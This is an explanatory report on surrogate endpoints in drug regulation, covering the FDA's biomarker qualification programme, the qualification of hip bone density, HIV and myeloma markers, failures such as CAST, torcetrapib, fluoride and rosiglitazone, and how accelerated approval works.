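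None of the 8 was a surrogate endpoint. Half were safety biomarkers, which are used to detect harm from a drug. Only 5 of the 61 accepted projects involved surrogates. Four of those 5 teams had submitted a qualification plan, and the FDA had accepted three of those.

| Step | Median time | Projects counted | Overrun against FDA target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 6 months | 43 | 3 months |
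| Team writes the qualification plan | 32 months | 16 | no target |
| The same step, surrogates only | 47 months | 4 | no target |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 months | 13 | 7 months |

Reviews of letters seem to have become slower. The median review time was 5.1 months for the 31 letters submitted before the FDA finalised its guidance in November 2020, and 13.4 months for the 12 submitted afterwards. Reviews of plans submitted since the guidance took a median of 11.9 months, but there were only 10.

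The figure for surrogates is especially uncertain because it comes from only four projects. It also excludes teams that have not finished their plans. About half of all accepted projects were still at the letter stage, and Collins and colleagues think many of these teams were still writing their plans. If so, the typical time is longer than the table shows.

Collins and colleagues could not calculate how long the whole qualification process takes, because the database lists only the date of qualification for finished projects. The median times for the early stages are six months for the letter, 47 months to write the plan for a surrogate and 14 months to review it. Together they come to 67 months, or about five and a half years, before the team can submit its full package. These medians come from different sets of projects, so the sum is a rough illustration, not an estimate for any real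 marker.

### Bone density: from 2013 to 2025

Hip bone mineral density (BMD) is the only surrogate to have completed the programme. The project behind it began in 2013 under the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a non-profit that runs research partnerships between government, companies and universities. The project is now called SABRE, for Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint.

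Bone density had been used as a surrogate before. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), drug trials used it until one found that fluoride raised women's bone density without reducing their fractures. From the mid-1990s, the FDA approved osteoporosis drugs based on large trials that measured fractures. SABRE was therefore trying to restore trust in bone density as a surrogate.

SABRE's leaders did not need to run new trials, because nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured both bone density and fractures. But the data were scattered across many companies, and the leaders told IFP that gathering them took more time than anything else. Some datasets had changed hands through mergers or licensing deals, and the team had to find out who owned them. Companies were mostly willing to share, but each transfer needed its own legal agreement, and nobody could release interim results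 from trials still in progress.

FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), which carries a 2016 submission date but describes the project as of August 2018, lists 55 trials with 155,189 patients. A few of the datasets were still on their way. The files came in many formats, and the team converted them all to one template. It froze the dataset in 2018, after the data on a drug called odanacatib arrived. The final count, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), was 52 trials and 160,000 patients, with data from about 15 companies. (ASBMR is the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, which supports SABRE together with FNIH.)

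The team spent roughly $2 million on this work over more than a decade, according to IFP. A single late-stage osteoporosis trial with a fracture endpoint often costs over $500 million. Most of the $2 million came from drug companies, with small grants from bodies such as the National Dairy Council. The leaders were academics who fitted the work around their teaching, research and patients.

The main result appeared in *Treatment-related changes in bone mineral density as a surrogate biomarker* (2020), which tests trial-level surrogacy using 23 placebo-controlled trials with 91,779 participants. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) repeats the analysis for shorter treatment periods, using 22 trials with 122,235 participants. Brackets in this table give 95% confidence intervals.

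| Type of fracture | R-squared, density at 12 months | R-squared, density at 24 months | Smallest gain at 24 months that predicts fewer fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine | 0.59 (0.19–0.75) | 0.73 (0.33–0.84) | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 (0.00–0.54) | 0.41 (0.02–0.65) | 3.07% |
| Anywhere but the spine | 0.27 (0.01–0.52) | 0.53 (0.11–0.72) | 2.13% |

Vilaca and colleagues say there is no established cut-off for R-squared, though the literature suggests 0.65 as a target. Hip density at 24 months meets that target for spinal fractures but not for hip fractures, the most harmful kind. The hip fracture result is also very uncertain, with an interval that runs from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. This is because hip fractures are rare. The 24-month analysis included 80,502 people but only 837 hip fractures, and each of its 14 trials counts as a single data point.

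The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect. A new drug would have to raise hip density by about 3% more than placebo before the older trials would support a confident prediction of fewer hip fractures. IFP notes that only drugs already shown to work in large trials, such as denosumab, had met a threshold that high.

Density also did not meet Prentice's key condition, at least as the team measured it. Changes in hip density explained between 44% and 67% of the reduction in fractures, depending on the type of fracture, so a good part of the drugs' benefit seemed to come from something else. If the rest of the effect also helps patients, a regulator who relies on density will underestimate the benefit rather than approve a useless drug.

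**Getting a decision.** Published accounts disagree about the dates, mainly because the documents have similar names. IFP says that the team submitted its letter of intent in 2018 and that the FDA accepted a "full qualification plan" in 2022. ASBMR (2023) announced in November 2023 that the team had just submitted its "full qualification plan", which must be a different document from the one IFP describes.

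The project's records explain most of this. FNIH's update quotes the FDA's response to an "original Letter of Intent in 2016", so the 2018 date probably refers to the paperwork that moved the project into the new three-stage process. NIH RePORTER's *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* (2022), the summary of a federal grant to the team, says the FDA had by then approved the letter and the qualification plan. A later grant summary, NIH RePORTER's *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD as a surrogate*, says the team submitted its final package in August 2023. The FDA had therefore accepted the stage-two plan by 2022, and the document announced in November 2023 was almost certainly the stage-three package.

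In March 2024, the FDA promised a ruling within 10 months (ASBMR, 2024). It qualified the marker on 19 December 2025, 11 months late.

| Period | Main work | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2018 | Finding, obtaining and standardising trial data | about 5 years |
| 2018 to August 2023 | Analysis, publication and agreeing a plan with the FDA | about 5 years |
| August 2023 to December 2025 | FDA review of the full package | 2 years 4 months |

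The stages overlapped. The team presented early results in 2016, while it was still collecting data, and published new analyses during the final review. One of these, *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, addresses the concern that future trials may compare a new drug with an existing one instead of a placebo. Even so, the final review took less than a fifth of the total time.

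The FDA granted more than the team had first requested. In 2018 the team proposed three conditions: a minimum gain in bone density, trial evidence that the new drug reduced spinal fractures, and further studies after an accelerated approval. In its December 2025 announcement, the FDA called the marker a validated surrogate and mentioned none of these conditions.

The FDA accepted hip density for one company's trial five months before qualification. In July 2025, Entera Bio (2025) announced that the FDA had agreed in writing to a single 24-month trial of its tablet EB613, with hip density as the main measure of success. The trial would also track new or worsening spinal fractures. IFP objects that such private deals defeat the purpose of the programme, which was to replace them with a public standard. But the agreement also suggests that SABRE's evidence had largely persuaded the FDA before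 the formal process ended.

Entera Bio has since planned a 12-month version of the trial, but the evidence for it is weaker. At 12 months, the R-squared for hip fractures is 0.27, with an interval that reaches zero.

### HIV: a few years

Regulation of HIV drugs moved much faster because the disease killed people so quickly. In the trial behind the first approved drug, AZT, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died within about six months, compared with 1 of the 145 on the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987 based on this difference in deaths, so it didn't need a surrogate.

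Patients soon needed alternatives and could not wait for a long trial of each one. In October 1991 the FDA approved didanosine largely because it improved patients' CD4 counts. The evidence for CD4 as a surrogate was thin at the time and had not improved much by 1996, when Fleming and DeMets compared its reliability to a coin toss.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, turned out to be a better marker. Scientists from companies, universities and government pooled data from trials with more than 5,000 patients and found that the more a treatment lowered viral load, and the longer it stayed low, the less likely patients were to get sicker. They presented this finding to an FDA advisory committee in July 1997. The agency later accepted viral load for ordinary approval as well as accelerated approval. In guidance issued in October 2002, it asked for 24 weeks of data for accelerated approval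 and 48 weeks for ordinary approval.

The marker went from routine tests to acceptance for ordinary approval in only a few years. As in SABRE, researchers pooled patient data from many trials of several drugs and compared the drugs' effects on the marker with their effects on the outcome.

### Blood pressure: accepted first, tested later

Regulators accepted blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint before any large randomised trial had shown that lowering it helped patients. Chlorothiazide, the first thiazide diuretic, went on sale in the United States in 1958 as a drug that lowered blood pressure.

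The first convincing trial came from the Veterans Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, in 1967. It included 143 men with very high blood pressure. Serious complications occurred in 27 of the men on placebo and 2 of those on treatment. A second trial, in 1970, extended the finding to men with less severe hypertension. Later trials covered other patients and other classes of drug. In 2011 the FDA issued guidance encouraging companies to state on drug labels that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of strokes and heart attacks.

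How long blood pressure took to be accepted therefore depends on what counts as acceptance. Regulators relied on it from the start, the first good evidence arrived about nine years after chlorothiazide, and the argument over newer drug classes continued into the 1990s. IFP gives an R-squared of only 0.58 for diastolic blood pressure and stroke, below the 0.65 that critics might require of a new marker. Doctors trust blood pressure because dozens of trials that measured real outcomes had consistent results, which an R-squared does not fully capture.

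### Myeloma: halfway there

Multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, is a more recent case. Outcome trials are slow because treatments have improved and many patients now live for years before the disease returns. Researchers proposed using *minimal residual disease* as a surrogate endpoint. This is the small number of cancer cells that sensitive tests can still detect in the marrow after treatment. A typical test can detect one cancer cell in 100,000 cells.

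The FDA published guidance on minimal residual disease as a marker for blood cancers in January 2020. On 12 April 2024, its cancer advisory committee voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using the marker for accelerated approval in myeloma. Two research groups had provided that evidence by pooling data from many trials. One of them, led by the myeloma specialist Ola Landgren, published its meta-analysis in the journal *Blood* later that year.

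The vote was for a reasonably likely surrogate, not a validated one. Patients with no detectable disease did clearly better than others, but the link between a treatment's effect on the marker and its effect on the outcome was weaker and less certain. This evidence was enough to support accelerated approval but not ordinary approval. More trials will have to finish before anyone can say whether the marker should be treated as validated.

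The vote was also a form of acceptance outside the qualification programme. Collins and colleagues list minimal residual disease among the markers that need pooled data from several companies and could serve many drugs. The programme was supposed to help markers of this kind.

### Why some were faster

| Marker | When regulators first relied on it | When strong evidence from pooled or large trials arrived |
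|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | by 1958 | from 1967 |
| CD4 count | 1991 | it never did |
| HIV viral load | mid-1990s | 1997 |
| Minimal residual disease in myeloma | 2024 vote, accelerated approval only | still incomplete |
| Hip bone density | before the mid-1990s, then again in 2025 | 2020 |

Urgency explains why regulators relied on some markers early. People with AIDS would have died without treatment while the FDA waited for better evidence, so it accepted a higher risk of error. Osteoporosis already had several effective drugs, and the harm from waiting was less visible. IFP argues that this harm was still large, because companies stopped developing new drugs for the disease.

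But urgency can only make a regulator more willing to act on weak evidence, such as the evidence for CD4 count. Strong evidence for viral load came fast because the outcomes came fast. In the AZT trial, 14% of the placebo group died within six months, whereas about 1% of participants in SABRE's analysis broke a hip over years of follow-up. A few modest trials can provide enough data to test a marker for a common, early outcome, while testing a marker for a rare, late one takes tens of thousands of patients.

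Pooling data was decisive for viral load, myeloma and bone density, but it did not always save time. Government-funded networks ran many of the HIV trials, so much of the data was held in a few places. For bone density, SABRE had to negotiate with about 15 companies, none of which had much to gain, because every competitor can use a marker once it is qualified. IFP cites liver stiffness as an exception. Two companies are paying to qualify it as a surrogate, and each owns technology that measures it.

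### Caution or poor organisation?

IFP thinks SABRE should have been quick, whatever the outcome. The marker was decades old, its biology was well understood and all the trials had already been done. On this view, most of the 12 years were spent finding files, raising money and waiting for a slow agency.

There is good evidence for this. FNIH's update mentions two earlier studies of trials conducted before 2002 that linked gains in bone density to fewer fractures. One covered 12 trials with 21,404 women and the other 18 trials with 26,494. Dennis Black, one of SABRE's leaders, told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the work. Tracing the owner of a dataset after a merger probably does not protect patients.

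However, a decision based on those early studies would have been riskier than it looks now. They covered only drugs that slow bone breakdown. According to FNIH's update, the next drugs will most likely be ones that build new bone, and a marker validated on one class of drug may fail on another. SABRE's later dataset included several bone-building drugs. The early studies also relied on published averages from trials that measured density at different times and defined fractures differently. Individual patient records solved both problems, but someone had to collect them first.

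The FDA also had reasons to be careful. It had once trusted bone density and then had to stop. Qualification lets every company use the marker, so an error could spread across a whole class of medicines. SABRE was also the first surrogate to go through the process. IFP accepts that extra caution is reasonable for a decision with such a wide effect. But caution does not obviously explain why the agency set itself a deadline of January 2025 and then took until December, while letting one company go ahead in the meantime.

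The first five years look mostly like poor organisation, although some of the wait was for trials to finish. The last period, just over two years, could be either. The middle period was probably a mixture, since the team was doing real analysis, but part-time and with little money.

IFP also argues that a newly discovered marker might take several decades to be accepted, since an established marker with existing data took over a decade. That seems too strong, because regulators accepted viral load within a few years even though it was a new measurement. The prediction is more plausible for markers of slow diseases, where researchers would have to run long trials from scratch.

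### Proposals for reform

Collins and colleagues want a separate programme for markers of how patients respond to treatment, including surrogates. It would let teams submit evidence in instalments and get feedback on each. They also want some of the fees companies pay for drug reviews to fund this work in the FDA's specialist divisions. Meetings and feedback would have deadlines, as they already do for drug applications. A pilot scheme for rare diseases offers closer contact with the FDA, but only for an endpoint tied to a particular drug under development, so it doesn't produce a marker that everyone can use.

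The FDA has made smaller changes. In its 2026 outline for letters of intent, it tells teams they can request a meeting before they submit anything. This could spare some teams a wasted application, though it does not address the length of the reviews.

IFP puts more weight on data and funding. Researchers can already request trial data through several portals, but the portals do not work together, and most require a separate application for each study. IFP wants shared infrastructure for data from past trials, and it treats validation as a public good that private companies will always underfund.

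SABRE's dates suggest how much time each reform could save. If the FDA had ruled within 10 months of receiving the package in August 2023, the top of the range it first proposed, the decision would have come in June 2024. That is a year and a half earlier, but only about an eighth of the total time. If the trial data had been available in one place from the start, the team might have saved several years. A marker that still needs new trials would face a long wait even with both reforms, because the trials would have to run until enough hip fractures had occurred.

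## What happened when trusted markers proved wrong?

The failures in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams have happened with real drugs, and some of them led to deaths. The four most important cases here are heart-rhythm drugs, the cholesterol drug torcetrapib, fluoride for weak bones and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In each case, the treatment improved the marker. These cases are the best evidence that regulators had good reasons to take their time, although the evidence against rosiglitazone is weaker than people often claim.

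### Heart-rhythm drugs

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and the main pumping chamber then sometimes contracts before it has filled. These extra beats can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone shocks the heart back to normal. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would reduce sudden deaths.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes extra heartbeats as a risk factor for cardiac death after a heart attack. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, but nobody had shown that suppressing them saved lives. According to Wiki Journal Club, the trials that tested this in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle the question.

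The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute then ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which was large enough to count deaths. Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a plan to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors at 27 centres from June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients who responded were randomly assigned to a drug or placebo. This made CAST an unusually direct test, because the drugs were already known to improve the marker in the people who took them.

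In April 1989 the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final analysis covered an average of 10 months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

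The totals, which NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991) also gives, amount to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Doctors would have found this hard to notice in their own practice, because heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly anyway. The death rate among patients on the drugs could also have looked fairly normal next to figures from earlier studies. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) puts deaths in the placebo group at 3.9% in a year, which was low by the standards of those studies.

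The reasoning had left out the possibility that the drugs themselves could cause fatal rhythms. One proposed explanation, described in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017), is that the drugs slow the electrical signal, which gives it more chance to circle back into recovered tissue and trigger that tissue again. This is an example of diagram D, where the drug has a second effect that the marker does not capture. It may not explain all the deaths, since more patients on the drugs also died of shock after another heart attack, and the investigators did not know why.

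CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the protocol to try to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not on it.

All three drugs block sodium channels in heart cells. Lane and Tinker also describe a trial in similar patients of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels instead. Of the patients on d-sotalol, 5.0% died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. The doses altered the heart's rhythm more than a modern trial would allow, but the result suggests that the danger was not limited to sodium channel blockers.

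### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others. A doctor quoted by MDedge said drugs of this class raised HDL by 50% to 100%, far more than the next best drug, and that he and his colleagues had high hopes for torcetrapib. But Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007), in *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, cautioned that the effects of HDL raised this way were still uncertain.

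The manufacturer, Pfizer, tested this in the ILLUMINATE trial. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and low-density lipoprotein (LDL), the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. A regulator looking at either marker would have expected a benefit.

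Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, when an interim count showed 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician. In the published analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%) and the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25%.

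The torcetrapib trial had about 7,500 patients in each group, and at the interim analysis there had been about one extra death for every 240 people on the drug. In a trial the size of CAST, the same death rates would have produced about 8 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 5 in the other, a difference too small to stop a trial.

Torcetrapib raised blood pressure by an average of 5.4 points, which was the obvious possible explanation for the deaths. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium fell more than the median, but the investigators looked for this pattern only after they had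 the results, so it suggests a possible cause without establishing one.

If an unrelated side effect was torcetrapib's only problem, another CETP blocker without it should have helped patients. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues tested one in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*. Evacetrapib improved the cholesterol markers too, but 12.9% of patients on it had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. So raising HDL in this way probably did much less good than doctors expected, and torcetrapib probably also did harm by some other route.

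Artery scans correctly indicated that torcetrapib would not help patients, but they could not have shown that it would cause deaths. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that, in separate trials, the drug had no effect on plaque build-up in the heart's arteries or on the thickness of artery walls in the neck. These measurements are closer to the disease than HDL is.

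### Fluoride and bone density

Women with low bone density break more bones, and fluoride makes bone denser. *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990) described it as the only known treatment that stimulated the growth of new bone. Uncontrolled studies also suggested that patients who took it had fewer spinal fractures. *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* reports that eight European regulators had approved fluoride before a randomised trial challenged it.

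Some researchers already doubted that the new bone was sound. In the early 1980s the NIH asked for proposals for trials that would count fractures. In the larger of the two trials that followed, 202 women with osteoporosis took calcium plus either 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years.

| | Fluoride (101 women) | Placebo (101 women) |
|---|---|---|
| New spinal fractures | 163 | 136 |
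| Other fractures | 72 | 24 |

Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% relative to placebo, but women on fluoride had no fewer spinal fractures and three times as many fractures elsewhere. Most of the non-spinal fractures were incomplete, but Lindsay notes that complete ones were also about twice as common. The second trial, which Kleerekoper describes, tested the same dose in a group of 84 women and also did not show a benefit.

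IFP explains that fluoride changes the chemical composition of bone mineral, making it denser but more brittle. Doctors cannot tell good mineral from bad with a density scan. Their spine readings were also a poor guide to the rest of the skeleton. In the larger trial, density rose by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone but fell by 4% in the shaft of a forearm bone, which is mostly hard outer bone.

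Even in these women, higher spinal density seemed to help up to a point. Beyond that point, it was associated with more fractures, particularly if density had risen fast. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, reanalysed the larger trial with up to six years of data on some women. As density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, the rate of spinal fractures fell to 24 per 100 women per year, but at 1.6 grams it was 52. Riggs and colleagues thought lower doses of fluoride might work.

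*Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* claims that slow-release fluoride cut spinal fractures by 70% to 80%. But Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the fluoride trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and found no reduction in spinal fractures, and an increased risk of other fractures at higher doses.

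### Rosiglitazone and blood glucose

People with type 2 diabetes have high blood glucose, which damages blood vessels over time, and they have more heart attacks than other people. Doctors therefore hoped that lowering glucose would protect the heart. The usual marker is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the past few months. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) says that US and European regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 and 2000 because short trials showed that it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c.

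In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski raised the alarm about rosiglitazone. They pooled 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% to 98%, so the data only just ruled out no effect, and a few more or fewer heart attacks could have changed the conclusion. Most of the trials were short, and their investigators had not set out to count heart attacks.

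A larger trial, RECORD, followed 4,447 patients for about six years. It compared adding rosiglitazone to an older diabetes drug with combining two older drugs. According to the trial's 2009 report in *The Lancet*, 321 patients on rosiglitazone died of cardiovascular disease or went into hospital for it, compared with 323 in the other group. Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29. Heart attacks were also slightly more common on rosiglitazone, but chance could easily explain that difference.

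Critics distrusted RECORD because doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and because the investigators had classified some events in ways the critics disputed. In 2010 the European regulator suspended rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it on the market with tight restrictions. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the RECORD cases independently and got similar results. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

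Ciani and colleagues end their account with rosiglitazone's withdrawal in 2010, which happened in Europe but not in the United States. *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease* (Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues, 2014) treats the increase in heart attacks as a fact, but the evidence is not that strong. The evidence for heart failure is much stronger, and the cause is known. The drug makes the body retain fluid, which strains a weak heart, and HbA1c does not show this.

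RECORD could not test whether lowering glucose protects the heart, because patients in the comparison group also took glucose-lowering drugs. A good HbA1c result was still not enough to establish that rosiglitazone was safe, as the trial showed.

### Was the mechanism at fault, or the sponsors?

Philosophers disagree about the lesson of CAST, as Leefmann (2021) describes in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*. Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that relying on mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence about how a treatment should work, can be fatal when the mechanism is complicated and poorly understood. He thinks statistical evidence from randomised trials is often a better guide.

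Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out how doctors came to trust the mechanism in the first place. According to Leefmann, his argument has three parts:

- Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress them.
- The FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led it had company support, most of the speakers favoured extra beats, and he cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted the marker, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit.
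- Companies then promoted the drugs by publishing the same studies several times, sending doctors reprints and paying for seminars.

On this account, the companies made a disputed idea look settled, which Leefmann calls manufactured certainty. He assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is correct and does not check it.

Howick is right that the mechanism was weak evidence for the drugs, but CAST supports a narrower conclusion than his. The reasoning assumed that extra beats cause sudden deaths and that the drugs do nothing else that kills people. CAST refuted only the second assumption, since the drugs may have prevented some deaths while causing more. Much of the support for the first assumption was itself statistical, because it came from population studies. A randomised trial that counted deaths outweighed the mechanistic reasoning, and such a trial would outweigh most other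 kinds of statistical evidence as well.

CAST is also a selected example, since people discuss it because the mechanism failed. Regulators accepted blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint in the 1950s on similar reasoning, and later trials proved them right. To know how far to trust mechanisms in general, we would need to count the successes as well as the failures.

Holman's history, if correct, explains why the FDA approved the drugs without counting deaths and why so many patients took them, but not why the drugs killed people. If the conference had been fair and the FDA had demanded a trial with deaths as the endpoint, that trial would presumably have found what CAST found, but earlier and with far fewer people exposed.

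The other cases suggest that a plausible mechanism can fail without this kind of sponsorship. Pink Sheet reports that the NIH supplied a non-commercial fluoride preparation for both American trials, so it is hard to blame a company for American doctors' hopes. The company with the most to gain from torcetrapib paid for the trial that ended the drug's development. Still, Holman has identified a real problem, because agreement among experts is much weaker evidence if an interested company helped choose them.

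Both arguments apply to interpretability, though this is an inference that neither philosopher makes. An interpretability finding is evidence about mechanism, so it can be correct about one part of a model and miss another part that matters more. The researchers who report it may also work for the company that wants to release the model.

### How much do surrogates overstate benefits on average?

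Four famous failures say little about the typical drug. Ciani and colleagues cite a broader estimate from a 2013 study that Ciani also led. It compared trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients. The measure was a ratio of odds ratios:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{\text{OR}_{\text{patient outcome}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{surrogate}}}$$

An odds ratio below 1 means that the treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome. The comparison divided the odds ratio in the other trials by the odds ratio in the surrogate trials, so a result above 1 means that the surrogate trials reported larger benefits. The adjusted result was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04).

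Suppose trials of patient outcomes typically find an odds ratio of 0.80, a 20% reduction in the odds. Surrogate trials would then typically find $0.80/1.46\approx0.55$, a 45% reduction. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the reduction would be 24%, a trivial overstatement, or 61%, a very large one.

The estimate also compares trials of different treatments. Adjustment can remove some of the differences between the trials, but probably not all. A drug may well change even a good marker more than it changes the outcome. This misleads only those who treat the marker result as the benefit to patients. The surrogate threshold effect avoids that mistake by using past trials to convert the effect on the marker into an effect on the outcome.

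The 1.46 figure also can't serve as a correction factor for a particular drug, because it is an average over many treatments and a single drug can be far from it. Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib improved their markers but harmed patients, so even the predicted direction of their effect was wrong.

Trial reports often give readers little help in judging whether a surrogate is valid. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 randomised trials published in 2005 and 2006. Of the 107 that used a surrogate as the main outcome, only about a third discussed its validity.

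### What a failure does to trust in a marker

Fluoride damaged bone density's reputation as a marker. In his 1990 editorial, Lindsay asked whether any treatment that added bone to an already damaged skeleton could make it strong again. In a 1991 trial of the next drug, etidronate, one group of patients seemed to have more fractures in the third year. Etidronate reduced fractures overall, and the investigators thought the third-year result was probably chance, but IFP argues that people took it more seriously because of fluoride.

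The FDA had some doubts about bone markers even before fluoride failed. When it approved calcitonin for osteoporosis in 1984 based on total body calcium, it required the company to study fractures afterwards, according to Pink Sheet. It became much stricter after fluoride failed. FDA's *Guidelines for Preclinical and Clinical Evaluation of Agents Used in the Prevention* (1994) warned that a rise in bone density "cannot be assumed to result in reduced risk of fracture", and named fluoride as an example.

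The guidelines did not reject density altogether:

| Use of the drug | Main endpoint the FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| Oestrogen, to prevent or treat osteoporosis | Bone density |
| Other drugs, to treat osteoporosis | Fractures |
| Other drugs, to prevent osteoporosis | Bone density, normally only after a treatment trial had shown fewer fractures |

Oestrogen kept the easier route because population studies had linked it to fewer fractures. The FDA also asked companies to test bone strength in two animal species, including rats, to detect drugs that, like fluoride, produce dense bone that breaks easily.

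The bone researcher Khosla told Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials, new osteoporosis research* (2021) that fluoride would never reach a clinical trial today, because animal tests would stop it first. IFP agrees and calls fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone rather than altering its chemistry. The FDA still kept its fracture requirement. Its advisers wanted fractures as the main endpoint as late as 2002, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA seeks osteoporosis trial design comments* (2004), and the agency did not qualify hip density as a surrogate endpoint until 2025.

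The FDA probably generalised too far from fluoride, but in 1994 it had no way to know how unusual the drug was. Animal tests could detect brittle bone, but they could not show how much a given rise in density would reduce fractures in women. The strict rule helped to provide that evidence. Companies had to count fractures while they measured density, so SABRE later had dozens of trials in which to compare the two.

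After ILLUMINATE, researchers could blame torcetrapib's side effects and continue to trust HDL as a marker. Eli Lilly went on to fund the large evacetrapib trial, which found no benefit. Blaming the drug was reasonable for fluoride but at best half right for torcetrapib, and researchers had no reliable way to tell the two cases apart without testing more drugs.

After rosiglitazone, according to Schievink and colleagues, the FDA required companies to run outcome studies of new glucose-lowering drugs to rule out harm to the heart. The agency still accepted HbA1c as evidence that a drug controlled diabetes, but no longer took it as reassurance about heart attacks.

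Schievink and colleagues also surveyed 74 people from regulators, drug companies and universities. Respondents scored HbA1c at only 2.6 out of 5 as a surrogate for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Blood pressure scored highest of the markers, at 3.6. Only 38% of those invited took part. They had not been asked the same questions before the rosiglitazone alarm, so the survey cannot show how much trust HbA1c lost. Most respondents still accepted surrogates in principle, and the use of scientifically validated ones scored 4.3 on average.

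## What happens when approval comes before the marker is validated?

The FDA wanted fracture results before approving most osteoporosis drugs. For serious diseases that lack good treatments, accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before showing that patients benefit. Many of the trials meant to confirm the benefit have finished late, and the agency has sometimes taken years to act on a bad result.

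### How accelerated approval works

The pathway came out of the AIDS crisis. In October 1988, activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. After approving the HIV drug didanosine on a marker, the agency issued a general rule in December 1992 for drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases. The process has five steps:

1. The company shows that the disease is serious and that the drug may have an advantage over existing treatments. It usually discusses the marker with the FDA in advance.
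2. It runs a trial that measures the drug's effect on the marker.
3. The FDA decides whether that effect is *reasonably likely* to predict a benefit to patients. If so, the company can start selling the drug.
4. The company runs a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients really benefit.
5. If the trial succeeds, the FDA *converts* the approval into an ordinary one. If it fails, or the company doesn't finish it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

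Each approval covers one *indication*, meaning one drug for one use. A cancer drug can therefore lose its approval for lung cancer and keep it for melanoma.

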